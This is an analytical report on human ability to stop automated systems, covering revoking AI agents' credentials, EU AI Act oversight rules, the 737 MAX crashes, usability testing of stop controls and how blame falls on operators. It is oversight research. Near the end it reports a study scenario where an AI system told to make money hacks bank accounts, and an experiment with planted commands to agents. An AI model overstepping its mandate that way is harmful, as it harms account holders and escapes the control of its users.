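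The 80 per cent figure for incidents without a stop holds up fairly well. Among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, the share was 83 per cent. The finding about missing authority is weaker because it depends on a coding rule. Perez told the models to treat deepfakes and similar content on platforms as cases of missing authority, although technology cannot reliably screen out such content either. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases of missing authority. If those 249 were counted as missing technology instead, the overall share missing authority would fall from 80 to 41 per cent. The rule affects the result for physical harm less, because it concerns content on platforms.

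### Cutting off access and undoing the damage

An agent's program uses credentials (passwords and digital keys) to access other systems, such as an email service or a bank. Revoking the credentials can stop the agent regardless of what the model writes, because those systems will then refuse the program's requests. Each agent should have its own credentials, so that its user can cut it off without losing access to the account or stopping other agents.

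Revocation may take time to work, because some services issue a key for a fixed period and do not check it again until it expires. If a key lasts an hour and an agent makes ten changes a minute, it will make 300 more changes, on average, after its user revokes the key. With five-minute keys, it will make 25. The drawback is that agents depend on a renewal service, and if that fails, they all stop. Perez describes proposals to build a similar limit into processors, which would run only while someone kept renewing their authorisation. Like the wireless emergency stop, this makes stopping the default, but somebody still has to decide when to refuse renewal.

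Suddenly revoking an agent's access resembles a category 0 stop. It may leave a job half done, for example with money taken from one account but not recorded in the other. If the agent isn't doing serious harm, it is better to cancel its scheduled tasks, let it complete or reverse what it has started, and then revoke its access. If it is deleting files, the user should revoke access first and repair the half-finished work later. The service also needs to check who is asking, or a stranger could stop the agent or take it over.

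Undo reduces the harm when a stop comes too late to prevent an action. Perez proposes delaying the point at which some actions become final, such as by holding a transfer before settlement or keeping deleted files recoverable, so that the user can still veto them after the agent has acted. This works only for actions that can wait, and a message meant to warn somebody is of no use if it is held. Undo also gets harder as other people respond to what the agent did. The shop owner can restore the old price in seconds, but cancelling the sales made at the wrong price is harder. Backups have to be outside the agent's reach, because an agent that can delete the files may be able to delete the copies too.

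### Rehearsed fallback and automatic stops

Stopping a system is easier to justify when people can manage without it. Perez proposes requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service while an AI system is off, such as sorting patients by urgency or authorising payments. A written plan is not enough, because staff may have forgotten how to carry it out. Rehearsals can reveal a missing password or a form that nobody understands, but they take staff away from normal work and cannot cover every combination of faults.

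Rehearsal might have helped at Urda if the controller did not know the procedures well, but less so if the cause was haste or understaffing. Controllers had long complained of too few staff and poor working conditions, according to Bustos, and some told El Español that they were under pressure to prevent delays. Controllers and drivers could also change how they confirm instructions. If the driver had to read back the procedure, the maximum speed and the position of the train ahead, the controller would have to look up the facts instead of answering yes. That would add perhaps a minute to each message, which is a lot when six trains are waiting, but much less than the 11 minutes the train lost the night before.

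Automatic stops avoid the delays of noticing, deciding and reaching for a control, but they still depend on detection. In 2004 a corroded underground pipe leaked gas into the basement of a Glasgow factory, and the factory exploded. The building had no gas detector, so nothing could have triggered an automatic stop. The equipment that performs the stop can also fail. In 2017 investigators found malicious software in a Saudi petrochemical plant that could reprogram its safety controllers, but only because the software had accidentally shut the plant down. An automatic stop should therefore be separate from the system it protects against, with its own sensors where possible.

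Automation can also control the restart. According to Igea, the LZB failure at Urda made all the trains stop immediately, so the danger returned only when people told them to move. An automatic speed limit could stay in force until the protection system works again or the signalling equipment confirms that the track ahead is clear, without relying on a controller to choose the right procedure. At 40 kilometres per hour, however, a train would need about 95 minutes to cross the 63 kilometres affected at Urda, compared with about 15 at 250. Most of those delays would turn out to be unnecessary. They would be easier to accept if the signalling could lift the limit section by section, because only trains without a confirmed clear track would have to travel slowly.

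## How rules define and test human controls, and why unusable ones pass

A rule can require that a control have certain features, that a person be able to do certain things with it, or require evidence that people have done them in a realistic test. Inspectors can check features most easily, but features are the weakest evidence of whether an operator can stop a system in time.

ISO 13850, an international standard for emergency stops on machines, mainly specifies features. Its 2015 edition defines an emergency stop as a function that a person starts with a single action. The button must be red, normally on a yellow background, and must stay engaged until someone resets it by hand. Resetting it must not restart the machine. The stop must work at all times and override the machine's other functions. An inspector can check most of these requirements in a few minutes with one machine and no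 operators.

These features help prevent slow, multi-step stops and unexpected restarts. The standard also calls for the button to be easy to reach and treats it as an addition to guards, not a substitute for them. But it sets no limit on how many seconds an operator may need. An emergency stop on the back of a driverless truck can have all these features and still force a rescuer to walk round the truck while it is moving.

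Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is mainly about capabilities. Regulators of medical devices and nuclear plants also expect evidence of performance.

| What the rule requires | Example | What an assessor can check | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feature | ISO 13850 | The button's colour, position and effect | The operator notices too late or cannot reach it |
| A capability | Article 14 | The interface, instructions and documents | A person could intervene in principle, but not in the time available |
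| Performance | Validation of medical devices and nuclear control rooms | How users did in a realistic test | The test leaves out part of the real emergency |

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider must build in the means of oversight or specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to take.

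The system must enable its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its limits, notice anomalies and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to interrupt the system through a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

This is much better than a bare requirement for a button. The list covers most of the five steps of an intervention, and the reference to a safe state matters because stopping can itself be dangerous. But the article contains no deadline, no success rate and no requirement to test the stop with users. Suppose a system can do serious damage in 10 seconds and its operator needs a minute to stop it. The provider could say that the operator can interrupt the system. A regulator could reply, with the better argument, that such oversight is not effective, but the article sets no numerical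 threshold that would settle the dispute.

The requirement on automation bias is even weaker. Overseers must be able to "remain aware" of their tendency to rely too much on the system, but awareness may not change what they do. Similarly, urging Mackworth's volunteers to be attentive did not improve how well they watched.

The easiest requirement to check is the one for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, border, migration and asylum work. If each person independently missed one wrong match in five, both would miss one in 25. But they may make the same mistake, because both are looking at a match the system has already proposed.

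Earlier proposals were more explicit about timing. *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025) traces the article to a 2020 White Paper in which the Commission listed possible forms of oversight. One was monitoring a system while it runs, with the ability to intervene in real time or deactivate it. The final article keeps the ability to intervene but omits the words "in real time". The Commission's expert group had also suggested that intensive testing could make up for weaker human oversight, which is sensible where a system acts faster than anyone can follow.

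Much of the enforcement relies on documentation. Perez writes that the provider must assess the oversight measures in its technical documentation and describe them in the instructions for use. If the documentation is missing and the provider does not correct this, national authorities can restrict or recall the system. Under the Act, if an authority finds that a compliant high-risk system still presents a risk, it must require the company responsible to remove that risk. This requirement could apply to an unusable stop function, but only after somebody discovers that it is unusable, and no public authority has the power to operate the stop itself.

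### Application dates and the missing standard

Article 14 does not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 amendment to the Act, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws (Annex I).

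One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. If a provider follows a harmonised standard (one that the EU has requested and listed in its Official Journal), its system is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. The standard will therefore largely determine what "effectively overseen" means in practice. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

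The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a notice from the German standards institute, lists the German public comment period as 7 August to 7 October 2026. The contents list DIN published includes clauses on the reaction timeframe, cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, overload, testing for automation bias, overriding or reversing an output, and the transition to a safe state.

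These are the right subjects, and a clause on reaction time fills a gap in Article 14. The clause's value will depend on whether providers have to measure how long overseers take to react or may just estimate it. *AI trustworthiness framework*, from the British standards body BSI, describes the draft as not specific to any sector. A standard that covers both loan applications and industrial robots can hardly set a single time limit, so it will have to prescribe a method for finding the right limit for each use.

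Developing standards faster may make them worse. CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an exceptional procedure for delayed AI standards, which allows them to skip the final vote if the public enquiry goes well and deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version. If they use this procedure for the oversight standard, an objection that its tests are too weak could fail to change the standard until after publication. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

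### Spain's guideline

Spain's AI supervision agency has published a non-binding guideline for companies that do not want to wait for the standard (AESIA, 2025). Its most useful idea is a "forced error" mode, which makes the system produce some wrong outputs during testing. For example, an insulin pump might propose an unsuitable dose, and the doctor would have to notice it, mark it as wrong and enter the right one. The provider builds the mode, and the deployer uses it before launch and for training.

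Forced errors, like the planted commands in Anthropic's experiment, test what people do rather than what they have read. AESIA restricts forced errors to test environments because a planted error in live use could cause a real one. The restriction makes sense for insulin doses, but doctors who know they are being tested may check more carefully than they would in normal work.

The guideline covers stopping a system in much less detail. It says that every system must have a mechanism for immediate deactivation and a plan for restoring the service, but it sets no time limit and proposes no test in which people try to use the mechanism. It lists 32 documents that can help a company show compliance. One is a manual that describes how to interrupt the system. Another describes the forced-error mode, but the list does not include the results of using that mode. A company could therefore produce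 all 32 documents without timing anyone trying to stop the system.

AESIA also recommends that a person validate each action in high-risk uses, even when there are many actions. This gives the person a chance to prevent harm that is hard to reverse. But evidence on approval fatigue suggests that this chance shrinks as requests increase, so a forced-error test should take place near the end of a long shift as well as at the start.

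For human oversight, the guideline refers readers to Part 1 of the European standard. That reference is out of date, because by May 2026 Part 1 of CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) covered only logging.

### How few AI rules require a stop

Few rules written for AI require a way to stop a system. Perez examined forty laws, standards, international agreements and company policies whose main purpose is to govern AI. Seven contain a binding requirement to stop a system or service, or to make stopping possible. Only three provide for stopping a system while it is running: the EU AI Act, an older Korean law on digital services, and Vietnam's AI law.

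The Korean law lets the head of any central government agency require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Perez doubts that this would work in a real emergency, because the power is spread across the whole government and no institution exists to exercise it. Vietnam's law is clearer, requiring developers and providers to correct, suspend or recall the system after a serious incident and allowing the authorities to order a suspension.

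The other four laws act on a service or its use. In California, for example, a provider has 96 hours to revoke a customer's licence if the customer has altered a system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-generated. The system keeps running for everyone else. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026 that has not become law, would require large developers to be able to shut their systems down and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so.

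The figure of seven in forty, or 17.5 per cent, depends on what is counted. Thirteen of the forty are similar state laws on companion chatbots, and counting those as one gives seven in 28, or 25 per cent. The total also includes company policies and voluntary standards, which are not legally binding. Perez left out laws on activities that existed before AI, such as vehicle codes, so the survey does not cover rules like UN Regulation No. 157, even though stopping an automated car is much more closely regulated than stopping a chatbot.

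Perez checked whether a rule requires a stop control, which is an easier test to meet than whether anyone can use the control in time. In its voluntary internal standard, Microsoft at least asks developers to record how long a rollback or a disabled feature takes to reach every endpoint. That measures the system's response time but not the minutes a person may need before giving the command.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

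Before the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the 737 MAX in 2017, Boeing showed that the aircraft had the right controls and tested pilots in a simulator. The tests left out most of what pilots would face in two later crashes, which killed 346 people.

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which made the nose rise too easily at steep angles of attack. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS worked only with the flaps up and the autopilot off, and it relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time. When that sensor gave a high reading, MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, up to a limit of 2.5 degrees, which took a little over nine seconds. Pilots could reverse the movement with electric trim switches on the control column. But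 if the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS started again.

Pilots could also flip two cutout switches to disconnect the electric motor that moved the stabiliser. After that, they could move the stabiliser only by turning a wheel beside their seats.

When Boeing assessed the danger of MCAS activating by mistake, it assumed that pilots would easily recognise the unwanted movement, counter it with the normal controls, trim the aircraft immediately and follow memorised procedures, according to a 2019 NTSB recommendation report. FAA guidance allowed these assumptions. A US House committee's final report in 2020 put the assumed response time at four seconds. In that time, MCAS would move the stabiliser about 1.1 degrees, less than half its full range.

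Because Boeing expected pilots to react fast enough to contain the failure, it rated the failure "major" rather than "catastrophic". FAA guidance allows a major failure up to about once in 100,000 flight hours, but a catastrophic one only about once in a billion. The lower rating made it acceptable to rely on a single sensor.

Boeing had a warning that the belief might be wrong. The House committee found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. The version of MCAS that Boeing eventually installed would complete its full movement in ten seconds.

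To check its rating, Boeing moved the stabiliser in a simulator as MCAS would and watched how pilots responded. The NTSB found that these tests did not reproduce the underlying fault, a bad angle-of-attack reading. In a real aircraft, that fault also sets off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagree. The pilots in the tests had only one problem to diagnose, and the trim wheel spinning beside them indicated it. Indonesian investigators also found that the stabiliser never moved the full 2.5 degrees in the tests before the pilot responded.

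### What the two crews faced

Lion Air Flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with an angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The captain's stick shaker started as the aircraft took off and continued for most of the flight. The pilots' instruments showed conflicting speeds and altitudes while they talked to air traffic control and looked for the right checklist. MCAS, an automated system, pushed the nose down more than 20 times. Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual, so they did not know it existed. The captain kept countering it with electric trim, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

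The aircraft had developed the same fault on its previous flight. That crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, used the cutout switches and landed safely. The switches could therefore work, but one safe landing was not good evidence that any two pilots would find them in time.

After the first crash, the FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots about the cutout switches. On 10 March 2019, an angle-of-attack sensor failed just after Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa. According to Ethiopia's preliminary report, the first officer called for the cutout switches about 35 seconds after MCAS first moved the stabiliser. The crew had chosen the right control, but MCAS had left the stabiliser pointing the nose down. Because the switches disconnected the stabiliser's motor, the crew had to move it by turning a wheel by hand. The first officer tried and told the captain it was not working.

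The air flowing over the tail resists the wheel, and this force grows with the square of the speed. The engines were still at take-off thrust, and the aircraft had reached its maximum operating speed of 340 knots. With the tail in the same position, the force at 340 knots is about 85 per cent greater than at 250. Pilots can reduce the force by letting the nose drop for a moment while they turn the wheel, but the aircraft then loses height, and the crew had little to spare.

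Two brief electric trim inputs near the end of the flight indicate that the crew had switched the motor back on. MCAS activated again, and the aircraft hit the ground about six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. On earlier 737s, pilots could cut off automatic trim commands and still use their own electric trim switches. On the MAX, the cutout disabled both, so pilots who stopped MCAS also lost the easiest way to reverse its trim inputs.

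The NTSB and the BEA later objected that Ethiopia's final report did not adequately cover the crew's performance, including the high thrust. The objection had merit, because the wheel would have been easier to turn at a lower speed. But the stick shaker was falsely warning of a stall, which gave the pilots a reason not to slow down. A test that included the stick shaker might have revealed this conflict.

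In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled FAA staff about MCAS. Fuller disclosure might have led the FAA to ask harder questions, but it would not have made the simulator tests realistic.

### What the FAA has changed

In its 2019 report, the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted manufacturers to consider every alert a failure could trigger when estimating how pilots will respond. It also wanted the FAA to develop both reliable methods for checking assumptions about pilots and standards for tools that help a crew identify the underlying fault.

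The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020 after Boeing redesigned MCAS. The software now compares two sensors and does not activate if they disagree substantially. It activates only once for each high reading, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the column. Pilots must train in a simulator before flying the aircraft. The revised procedure includes guidance that slowing down makes the trim wheel easier to turn and that both pilots may need to turn it together. These changes mostly reduce the need for pilots to respond quickly, which is safer than relying on them to do so.

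In December 2020, Congress passed a certification reform law that, among other things, requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. A second law, passed in 2022, requires a further check on the angle-of-attack reading and a way to silence false stall warnings. The deadline for existing aircraft depends on when the FAA certifies the largest version of the MAX. In 2024 the FAA revised its general rules on safety assessments for large aircraft, but the changes mainly concern hidden equipment failures rather than how pilots respond.

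### Tests with real users

Makers of medical devices have to test assumptions like Boeing's more directly. Under the international standard IEC 62366-1, the manufacturer identifies how people could cause harm while using a device, then evaluates the finished design in those situations. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes the final test, human-factors validation, in guidance from 2016. Under realistic conditions, representative users perform the critical tasks, those where a mistake could cause serious harm. They get only the training and instructions that ordinary users would get, with time to forget some of the training, and the test staff do not help them.

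The FDA sets no pass mark. The manufacturer has to examine every failure and near miss, ask the participant what happened and decide whether a design change would reduce the risk. If a nurse stops the wrong infusion pump, for example, the manufacturer may find that two pumps have identical buttons. This review is more useful than a score because it shows what to fix, but it also lets the manufacturer explain failures away.

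The NRC's guidance for reviewing control rooms, NUREG-0711, calls for integrated system validation, in which trained crews work through a range of normal and emergency scenarios on a realistic simulator, using the plant's actual procedures. The scenarios include equipment failures and heavy workloads, and some use the smallest crew the plant allows. The control room's designers do not serve as operators. The plant sets its pass criteria in advance and must resolve any failure to meet them. The method tests the people, displays, procedures and automation together, so a simulated sensor fault would set off all the alarms it would in the plant.

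Nuclear plants can do this partly because they already have simulators and trained crews. A small company that sells hiring software has neither, but it has a simpler scenario to reproduce.

### How many people to test

The FDA recommends testing with at least 15 participants from each group of users. That number comes from research on finding design problems. In one study of a software interface, random groups of 15 found at least 90 per cent of the known problems, and 97 per cent on average. A test with 15 people is far too small to prove that a control rarely fails.

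If each user fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* users succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a perfect result, at 95 per cent confidence, is the value of *p* for which that chance is 5 per cent:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If all 15 users in a test succeed, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the failure rate is 18 per cent. A stop function that 18 per cent of operators could not use would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing the test without a failure. Showing with the same confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent takes 299 users if all succeed, or 473 if one fails.

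| Users, all successful | Highest compatible failure rate | Chance that a control with a 5% failure rate passes | Chance that a control with a 0.5% failure rate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18% | 46% | 93% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 21% | 86% |
| 59 | 5% | 5% | 74% |
| 299 | 1% | Almost none | 22% |

The last column shows the drawback of a large test that allows no failures. It reliably rejects bad controls, but it also rejects a control that fails only 0.5 per cent of the time in almost four out of five tests. At an invented cost of €500 per participant, testing 299 people would cost about €150,000, compared with €7,500 for 15. Asking 15 people to make 20 stops each does not solve the problem, because only each person's first stop comes as a surprise.

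Measuring times instead of counting successes can extract more from a small group. Suppose 15 users stop the system with a median time of 5 seconds and a log standard deviation of 0.5, the same spread as in the earlier driving example. The best estimate is that 99 per cent of all users would finish within 16 seconds. Fifteen people do not pin down the spread precisely, so statisticians use a wider limit:

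limit = 5 × exp(3.52 × 0.5) ≈ 29 seconds

The factor 3.52 comes from standard tables for 15 observations, 95 per cent confidence and 99 per cent of the population. If 40 seconds are available, a test of 15 users is enough to conclude that fewer than 1 per cent would run out of time. If only 20 seconds are available, the designer has to test more people, make the control faster or stop relying on an operator. The calculation assumes that the times are lognormal even among the slowest users, whom a test of 15 people will rarely include. It also leaves out users who press the wrong button, whom the designer has to count separately.

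The certainty needed depends on how often people will need the control. If a fleet of machines has ten emergencies a year, an 18 per cent failure rate means almost two failed stops a year, while a 1 per cent rate means one every ten years.

A large sample cannot make up for an unrealistic scenario. Boeing's simulator tests moved the stabiliser without a stick shaker or conflicting instruments. Testing 300 pilots this way would have given a very precise estimate of how pilots respond to that simpler failure. Testing fifteen pilots with the full set of alerts would have been cheaper and far more informative.

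### Checklists or experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists and empirical tests as ways to check compliance with Article 14. An auditor with a checklist might ask whether the overseer has had adequate training and been made aware of automation bias, and whether there is a stop button. In an empirical test, overseers would supervise the system for a set time while researchers recorded whether the overseers noticed bad outputs, intervened when necessary and corrected the errors accurately.

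Checklists are cheap, and companies already know how to use them. They also make it clear to small businesses what they have to do. Langer and colleagues argue that uncertainty about compliance could discourage these businesses from using AI. But a checklist can confirm that oversight exists without showing that it works. It is also hard to know when a checklist is complete, because there is no obvious limit to the skills, working conditions and shift lengths it could specify.

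Experiments provide direct evidence, but they need time and people who know how to design them. A result from one workplace may not apply to another. A hospital might have to repeat the test after a software update or when new staff arrive, and nobody has settled how often to do so. Some requirements also lack a right answer to test against. Researchers can measure how long an overseer takes to stop a system, but they need to choose a definition of fairness before they can judge whether the overseer has correctly identified an unfair hiring decision.

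Neither method makes up for a lack of clear standards. Langer and colleagues warn that without them, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could justify whatever it had already built as the best possible option. Setting pass criteria before the test, as nuclear plants do, makes such after-the-fact justification harder.

One proposal is to combine the methods, for example by adding an experiment when a checklist result isn't clear enough. This would save money, but an unusable control may clearly pass a checklist. The 737 MAX had cutout switches, a trim wheel and a written procedure, and each would have passed. It would be better to require an experiment whenever a failed intervention could cause serious harm and people have little time to act. A checklist can be enough where people have days to correct a mistake.

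Testing may also cost less than it seems, at least for stop functions, because stopping has a clear outcome that researchers can time, unlike judging fairness. The provider could test what is the same for every customer, such as the screen layout, and publish the results. Each deployer would then test only what differs locally, such as where the operator sits and how many systems they supervise. Article 14 already divides oversight measures between provider and deployer in a similar way.

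Langer and colleagues present an argument, not an experiment, so they cannot say how often a control passes a checklist but users then fail to operate it. A study could measure this by giving the same systems to auditors and test users. Gaube and colleagues propose judging oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. That is the right goal, but serious accidents are usually too rare for a company to measure the reduction directly before launch. A practical substitute is to measure how often test users succeed in a staged emergency and how long they take.

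### A test protocol for a stop function

The following protocol combines these methods. It suits a stop that has to work within seconds or minutes.

1. Choose the most dangerous plausible failures. For each one, calculate the time available from the first sign that the operator could detect, and set the pass criteria before anyone takes part.
2. Test the equipment without users. Operate every stop control, including with a flat battery, a lost connection and a busy system, and use an independent sensor to measure how long the system takes to reach a safe state.
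3. Recruit at least 15 people from each group that will use the control, including new staff and night workers. Exclude anyone who helped to design it, and give participants only the usual training, some time before the test.
4. Give them ordinary work, then introduce the failure without warning and with every alarm it would really cause. Include some sessions near the end of a shift. If a live test would be dangerous, use a simulator or a disconnected copy of the system.
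5. Measure the time from the first sign until the system reaches a safe state. Record wrong controls, repeated presses and requests for help, and do not give hints.
6. Include some harmless disturbances that resemble the failure, and count needless stops. Otherwise a design that makes people stop the system at every alarm would appear to be perfect.
7. Find the cause of every failure, change the design and test it again with new participants. Compare the cautious time limit for 99 per cent of users, not the average, with the time available.
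8. Have the operators switch to fallback operation and restart the system, since a successful stop can still lead to an accident afterwards.
9. Repeat the relevant parts after any change to the software, alarms, staffing or layout.

If people still cannot stop the system in time after these changes, the designer should add an automatic stop or a limit that prevents the hazard, and should not count the operator as a safeguard against that failure.

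## How blame falls on the operator

After an accident, the operator is often the person closest to the harm. An operator who had a working control and didn't use it looks responsible, even if few people could have used it in time.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. Elish argues that the operator of an automated system can absorb blame in a similar way, but this protects the technology at the operator's expense. A moral crumple zone exists when people blame a failure on an operator who had only limited control over it. Companies may create one on purpose, but it can also arise by accident.

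At Three Mile Island, operators shut off the emergency pumps because their instruments misled them about the water level. Less than two weeks later, a front-page *Los Angeles Times* headline read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". That May, an Associated Press report mentioned only at the end that control rooms were often poorly designed. The clogging that set off the accident had been causing trouble for weeks, and the plant's managers had chosen to keep the reactor running. A presidential commission described systemic problems, but it too said the accident would have been a minor incident without "human failures".

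Elish finds a similar pattern in American coverage of Air France Flight 447 and explains it partly by how regulators certify autopilots. Under the certification standards, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take control. The standards cover the software but not how well a person can take over from it. If the handover fails, the pilot is therefore the only part of the system that can have malfunctioned under those standards.

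These cases cannot show how often operators take undeserved blame, because Elish chose accidents in which they had been blamed. Blame sometimes falls elsewhere. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. Its technicians could not tell that anything was wrong unless a patient reported pain. A newspaper headline blamed the computer, and many lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. Elish points out that months of inquiry had passed before the accidents became public. Operators are more exposed to blame straight after a well-publicised accident, while investigators are still looking for the causes, as they are at Urda.

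To measure how often operators take too much blame, researchers would have to sample accidents without knowing who took the blame, then compare each person's share of the blame with how much control they had. They would also need to decide how much blame each person deserved. Elish accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse, so some of the criticism of them was fair.

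### Human checks that shield the system

A rule that requires a human check can put someone in a position to take the blame before anything goes wrong. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of a medical chatbot that recommends medicines a patient should not take. The nurse, whose job has become checking the chatbot, is blamed for not catching the error.

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents, including laws, official guidance and material on tools that assess criminal defendants and child welfare cases. Twenty of them restrict decisions made solely by automated means, 14 stress human discretion, and 7 ask for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely.

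Green objects that people are bad at the checking these policies require. Police in London, for example, judged matches from live facial recognition to be correct three times as often as they were. Green also objects that a human check appears to deal with an algorithm's flaws, which makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed algorithm and later blame whoever did the checking. The agency can praise the algorithm as more objective than people, then point to human review when somebody questions it.

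Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. All three companies that had produced the system blamed its users. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, despite having acknowledged that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline.

When 96 of every 100 matches are wrong, human checking is a weak safeguard. If investigators reject nine in ten of the wrong matches and none of the right ones, they still accept about 10 wrong matches and 4 right ones, so about 70 per cent of the matches they accept are wrong.

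Green concludes that police should not use the technology at all. A police force could reply that a match is only a lead, and that even a poor source of leads is useful if investigators find independent evidence before arresting anyone. This defence is reasonable, but it also means the Detroit investigators deserved some of the blame. The leaders who chose the system had much more control over how often such mistakes would happen.

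Green's survey shows only what policies require, so Green relies on cases like Detroit to show who takes the blame when a check fails. Some checks do work, and Green cites an evaluation in which child welfare staff overrode many of a screening algorithm's errors. Green proposes that agencies publish evidence that their form of oversight works, and obtain public approval, before they adopt an algorithm. This would be slow, but it would make an agency's leaders answer for relying on a human check.

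### When the driver and the car both fail

Experiments can compare blame more systematically than case studies. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, by Awad, Levine and colleagues, reports five online studies about cases in which a car killed a pedestrian. Most of the cars had two drivers, one to drive and one to monitor and intervene, and either could be a human or a machine. Participants rated blame and, in some studies, causal responsibility on a 100-point scale.

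When only the monitoring driver made a mistake, people mostly blamed that driver, whether human or machine. When both drivers made mistakes, with the main driver heading for a pedestrian and the monitoring driver failing to swerve, people in the first two studies rated the human's blame about 17 points higher than the machine's. A machine also received less blame when it shared the car with a human. A machine main driver scored 68 when another machine monitored it and 57 when a human did, although it behaved the same way.

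The gap was much smaller in some of the later studies. It was about 11 points when 375 people read realistic news articles about the crash, but only 2.6 points when a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans read them. People blamed the human more in all five studies, so the direction of the effect is fairly certain, but its size is not. A difference of 2.6 points might not influence a real dispute.

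Those scenarios did not address whether the human had been able to prevent the crash. Researchers at Delft University of Technology examined this in an experiment with 250 licensed drivers. Each participant read one of five accounts in which a car drove itself for a long time, then suddenly needed the driver to take over, and the driver failed to do so. The driver had been attentive in one account and distracted in the other four, for seconds or minutes, by either the car's entertainment system or a wandering mind.

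Participants blamed distracted drivers about 10 points more than attentive ones, with no significant difference between drivers who had been using the entertainment system and those who had been daydreaming. They rated distracted drivers about 31 points lower for awareness of the situation and recognised that less aware drivers were less able to take over, but this reduced ability did not significantly lower the blame. Participants held the car about 65 points less responsible than the driver, and its maker about 56 points less.

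Distraction is an awkward way to vary ability, because it is also a reason for blame. Participants may have blamed distracted drivers less for being less able and more for not watching the road, so that the two effects roughly cancelled out. The result for daydreaming counts against this explanation, since nobody chooses to daydream. But participants gave similar reasons for blaming both kinds of distracted driver, and may have paid little attention to the difference. A cleaner experiment would keep the driver attentive and vary only the length of the warning, for example from 2 to 20 seconds. Most participants also had little or no experience of partly automated cars, and nobody told them how hard it is to supervise one.

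### People who work with AI

In most offices, the person who works with an AI system is not facing an emergency, and it may be unclear who made a mistake. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with between 296 and 602 participants. Participants were told about a team of two that made a harmful error while processing bank loans, such as discriminating against applicants, but not which member had caused it. They held a person 7 to 14 points more responsible, out of 100, when the teammate was an AI system than when it was another human.

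The effect also appeared when participants imagined that they were the human member. This is surprising because people usually try to shift blame away from themselves. Nyilasy and colleagues found evidence that participants saw the AI as less autonomous, and therefore saw the human as the one with real discretion. The researchers did not preregister the studies, meaning they did not publicly fix their methods and predictions beforehand. Every study involved bank loans.

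However, people sometimes see AI agents as having discretion. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told 50 people about a user who asked an AI system to make money. The system decided to hack into bank accounts. Participants gave it an average of 78 points of blame and the user 45. In a second experiment, a group who read that the user had told the system to hack the accounts gave the user 87 points and the AI 47. When Carro and Lagnado added the developer to the story, participants saw the user as less of a cause of the harm, but did not see the AI as less of one.

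Blame therefore depends partly on who chose the harmful step. A user who approves a dangerous command the agent proposed falls between the two cases, because the agent chose the step and the user allowed it. Most of the testers in Anthropic's planted-command experiment approved such a command. People might judge such a user almost as harshly as one who gave the order, though neither experiment tested this. If they do, an approval prompt would move blame from the agent to the user while preventing few mistakes.

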